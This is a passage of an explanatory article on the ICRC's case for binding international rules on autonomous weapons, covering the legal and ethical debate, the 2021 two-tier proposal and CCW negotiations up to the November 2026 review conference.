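The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also says that using many weapons at once that cannot recognise wounded or surrendering people could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

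The ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons against tanks, under strict limits, even though a tank may also have a wounded soldier inside. The difference is that the tank usually remains a military objective whatever has happened to its crew.

### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Human soldiers also shoot the wrong people. Chris Jenks, a law professor, told the ICRC in an interview that even disciplined soldiers are relatively inaccurate under stress, and that machines might discriminate better between targets. Jenks thought the law might eventually make it illegal not to use an autonomous weapon when one was available. But Jenks thought it unclear whether anyone could build a system that would pass a legal review, and expected offensive autonomous weapons to be used against other machines rather than people.

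Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes a similar case in *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, a UNSW Centre for Ideas talk. He assumes that wars will continue and finds what they do to civilians "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He believes engineers could design robots that follow IHL better than soldiers do. He favours regulation and a moratorium over a pre-emptive ban, and asks supporters of a ban how else they would protect civilians.

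The ICRC partly agrees. In its 2019 paper, it said that it does not oppose new military technology as such, and that more precise weapons may help to spare civilians. But it argues that precision depends on how people use a weapon. If the intelligence is wrong, even a precise weapon will hit the wrong house. The ICRC also said in 2018 that claims of lower risk to civilians lacked evidence and depended on the context, while the concern about dignity applied everywhere.

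Good trials might answer the objection about missing evidence, but they would not answer the one about dignity. If autonomous weapons did turn out to kill fewer civilians, anyone who rejected them for the sake of dignity would have to explain why the extra deaths were justified. The ICRC's 2018 report sets out both sides of this conflict without resolving it.

Armies may often be able to avoid the choice. Software that is good at recognising civilians could warn an operator or block a shot while a human still chooses the target. That would provide much of the benefit Arkin hopes for, except where communications fail or a human has no time to react.

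### Is programming a form of control?

Another objection is that autonomous weapons are already under human control. *Autonomous control is human control*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog that does not represent its official position, argues that an autonomous weapon is just a computer running instructions written by people. In its view, humans still make the decision, but earlier and in more general terms than they would with a rifle.

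The ICRC accepts some of this. It says in the 2025 paper that the decision to launch an attack is always human, even though some supporters of autonomous weapons speak of the machine "deciding". The disagreement is about whether a general decision made in advance is enough.

The ICRC said in 2018 that it is "not enough simply to say" that humans developed, deployed and activated the weapon; there must be a direct connection between the user's reasons for activating it in the particular circumstances and the results of the attack. In 2019 it told the GGE that control at the development stage could not by itself ensure compliance with IHL, because battlefields vary too much. For example, a programmer who sets a weapon to attack trucks of a certain shape cannot know whether refugees will be driving them two years later.

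The blog post says that some attacks may need a lot of direct human involvement, so it doesn't claim that good programming is always enough. It also says that users should rely on autonomy only as far as they can show that it meets the legal and ethical requirements. In practice, this position could lead to many of the same limits that the ICRC wants.

Machine learning makes the objection harder to defend. A reader of the post asked how programmers could control what a weapon learned later. The writer replied that developers would have to restrict what it could learn, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. The ICRC has since said a new review is necessary whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

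The writer also suggested separating the ethical case for human involvement from the question of whether it improves control of the weapon. If people find the arguments about dignity and public conscience persuasive, states could require a minimum of human involvement for those reasons alone.

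## What rules did the ICRC propose in 2021, and how have states responded?

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. About 100 states now want to negotiate a treaty, but the United States and Russia do not, and the CCW can act only by consensus. In November 2026, its members agreed to spend two years drafting "an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

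### What the proposal would allow and forbid

The first recommendation is to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. That would cover weapons that keep learning after activation and any others whose users could not reasonably anticipate what would trigger them.

Since the ICRC thinks existing law already prohibits such weapons, this rule would mostly clarify which weapons are banned. The ICRC set no threshold for "sufficiently", and said it wanted to discuss with states what the prohibitions would cover. It is unclear, for example, whether the rule would allow a well-tested image recogniser that no longer learns if nobody could explain its individual mistakes.

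The second recommendation is to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". This is a bigger change, because it would protect even enemy soldiers on a battlefield with no civilians. It would rule out a small drone that finds and attacks people by facial recognition, but it would not protect the crew of a tank, since the tank is the target. Some states guard borders and military bases with "sentry guns" that pick out human targets by themselves. These would stay legal as long as a person had to authorise each shot, but by 2021 companies were already offering versions that fire without authorisation.

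The ICRC's precedent for banning autonomous weapons that target people was the ban on anti-personnel mines, which their victims also set off. In 2021 it knew of no other autonomous weapons in use against people, so armies would have had little to give up, but that argument gets weaker as the weapons spread.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended a combination of:

- limits on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
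- limits on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale
- limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC based these rules on what armies were already doing. Most autonomous weapons in 2021 ran in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many were fixed in place.

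This is also the least exact part of the proposal, because "such as" and "a combination" leave it unclear whether every weapon needs every limit. If an enemy jammed a drone's radio link, a strict rule on supervision would forbid the drone to continue on its own, even though the ability to do so is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. A flexible rule might let it continue if its user had limited it to a small enough area and a short enough time.

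The table applies the proposal to some examples.

| Weapon | Under the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| A warship's gun shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | Allowed, within limits |
| A supervised loitering munition hunts radars over empty desert for 20 minutes | Allowed, within limits |
| The same munition hunts trucks in a town | Forbidden, if states adopt the limits the ICRC suggests |
| A gun fires by itself at anyone who approaches a fence | Forbidden |
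| A gun detects the person but waits for a guard to fire it | Not covered |
| A drone keeps learning what to attack during its mission | Forbidden |

### Why the ICRC asked for binding rules

The ICRC had called for "internationally agreed limits" since 2015, and Durham repeated the phrase in 2019. Until 2021, the ICRC did not specify whether these limits should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices.

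The ICRC then argued that binding rules would offer certainty and stability, and could fill gaps in existing law, especially on ethical concerns. It feared that without them, new military practices would erode the protection that IHL gives to victims of war. Such practices could spread quickly, because an army could make many of its remote-controlled weapons autonomous with a software upgrade or just a change of doctrine. Durham later gave a simpler explanation, that the ICRC had asked states for years and was not happy with the answers.

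The ICRC said political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could complement a treaty. A CCW review conference that December could have opened negotiations on one.

### Durham's part

Peter Maurer, the ICRC's president, announced the new position and addressed the review conference in December. Kathleen Lawand of the arms unit had spoken for the ICRC at the first CCW expert meeting in 2014, shortly before Durham became director. The 2021 paper lists no author and does not mention Durham. Its footnotes cite work by three members of the arms unit: Lawand, Neil Davison and Netta Goussac.

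Durham directed the department that did this legal work. In 2025 she recalled working with the president on the call for a treaty, which fits that role but does not show which parts of the proposal were her idea. The UN publishes participant lists and many statements from CCW meetings, so readers can check whether she spoke at any of them. She left the ICRC in 2022, before the joint appeals with the UN and before the GGE had a draft text.

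### The talks up to 2021

After three rounds of expert meetings, the CCW parties set up the GGE in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a human must have.

Russia and the US objected even to references to "human control" at one GGE session, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a treaty.

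During 2020 many states commented on the guiding principles, and the ICRC thought their views were converging. But the December 2021 review conference only extended the talks. It told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). The GGE could look at existing CCW protocols as examples, but had no mandate to negotiate a new one.

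The mandate gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. The ICRC was more diplomatic, regretting a "lack of clarity" but trusting that states would use the opportunity.

### Why some states oppose a treaty

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, and some states also consider national measures sufficient. In their 2023 *Joint call by the UN Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the UN and ICRC reply that states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. States do differ on this, and lawyers disagree even about when an attack begins.

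The objection has some force against the first of the ICRC's prohibitions. If indiscriminate weapons are already illegal, a state can reasonably ask why it needs a treaty to ban them again. The objection is much weaker against the second, because no existing rule expressly forbids a machine to select and kill enemy soldiers. National measures also depend on states taking them, and Durham noted in 2016 that few states complied with the duty to review new weapons.

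Military advantage is probably a bigger obstacle. The ICRC lists the benefits that supporters of autonomous weapons see in them:

- They can strike faster.
- They can keep an enemy out of an area without soldiers or constant monitoring.
- They can continue an attack when communications fail.
- They let a few people deploy large numbers of drones.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. A state that accepted limits could lose the benefits of these weapons while its rivals kept them.

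The ICRC replies that speed brings a risk of escalation and loss of control. Its short 2026 paper addressed to states, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, adds that common rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns. That argument may appeal to a government whose allies would all sign, but it is unlikely to persuade one that expects its enemies to refuse to sign or to cheat.

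Arkin and others expect autonomous weapons to follow the law better than soldiers do. The ICRC responded in 2021 that this argument makes the wrong comparison, because the choice is between humans using ordinary weapons against targets they pick and humans using autonomous weapons against targets they do not specifically pick. The ICRC concluded that autonomy makes every existing difficulty worse.

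The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't prove the conclusion, because a machine might still tell targets apart better than a soldier under stress, as Jenks suggested. In 2026 the ICRC added that the most technologically advanced wars had brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning about manufacturers' promises but weak evidence about autonomy, since armies in those wars used many kinds of weapon and chose how to use them.

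### The joint appeals and the draft text

Support for a treaty grew after 2021. The ICRC noted in 2023 that 32 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for urgent negotiations that February, in a communiqué issued in Costa Rica. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, Maurer's successor, jointly urged world leaders to negotiate a binding instrument and to finish by 2026 (IBNS, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

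In November 2023 the CCW parties responded to the growing pressure with another cautious mandate, asking the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). This allowed the GGE to draft the contents of a possible treaty before the parties had agreed to have one. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the 2026 review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*.

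In August 2024, the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a working draft that changed as the talks went on. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that states had no obligation to adopt the final version. Still, the draft gave them specific wording to debate, and 39 states judged the text ready for negotiations in 2025, as did the ICRC (2025).

Other CCW meetings went less well. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation. The next annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

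By December 2025 the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had reached provisional consensus on a definition. The definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the ICRC's definition, but under the same text "nothing has reached consensus until everything has".

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) compared a later draft with what the ICRC wanted. The draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. It also required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and weapons that work in a predictable and explainable way. These provisions cover much of the ICRC's first recommendation and part of its third.

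The draft entirely left out the second recommendation, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States had also removed a restriction, still in the text in December, that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. Without it, armies could use autonomous weapons against vehicles that are military only while soldiers are using them.

The ICRC asked states to put both rules into the text. For the ban on targeting people, it proposed wording that covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ICRC also cited risks beyond the battlefield: police forces might use such weapons, and armed groups, criminals or terrorists might get hold of them.

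Two months earlier, the ICRC had called the "two-tier" approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest "widely supported", and put weapons that target people in the prohibited tier. The draft shows that states can support two tiers without agreeing on which weapons to prohibit. The ICRC still considered the draft a "strong and sufficient" basis for starting negotiations. The concession was sensible because negotiators could still add a prohibition later, but a treaty based on the draft might leave out the ICRC's most distinctive demand.

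On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal. Their original deadline for a finished treaty was only months away, and they now asked states to use the November review conference to begin negotiating one.

The GGE held its last session the following week. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was in doubt. The GGE adopted a report by consensus that day, 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), described the report as "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations.

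### The review conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

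Løvold gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on.

On Friday night the supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. In place of a "protocol", they accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption as well. At about two in the morning the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. Delegates said that the head of the Russian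 delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The final text calls on states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, a small step forward from the earlier mandates.

| Year | What states agreed to work on, by consensus |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Possible measures |
| 2023 | A set of elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | An instrument |

The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument", in a press release that Ziegler reproduces. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should determine which weapons IHL can forbid and which weapons states can regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement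 but admitted to ABC News that the glass might be half empty. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric raised the issue in a speech to the UN Security Council. In the title of the published speech, the ICRC (2026) declared that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

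The diplomat's verdict seems about right. States now have a common task and a date, which they lacked in 2021, but Russia or the United States can still block any text in 2028, as they could in 2026. Løvold therefore argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, as most states did with anti-personnel mines. A majority could adopt binding rules there, though probably without the countries that most want to build the weapons.
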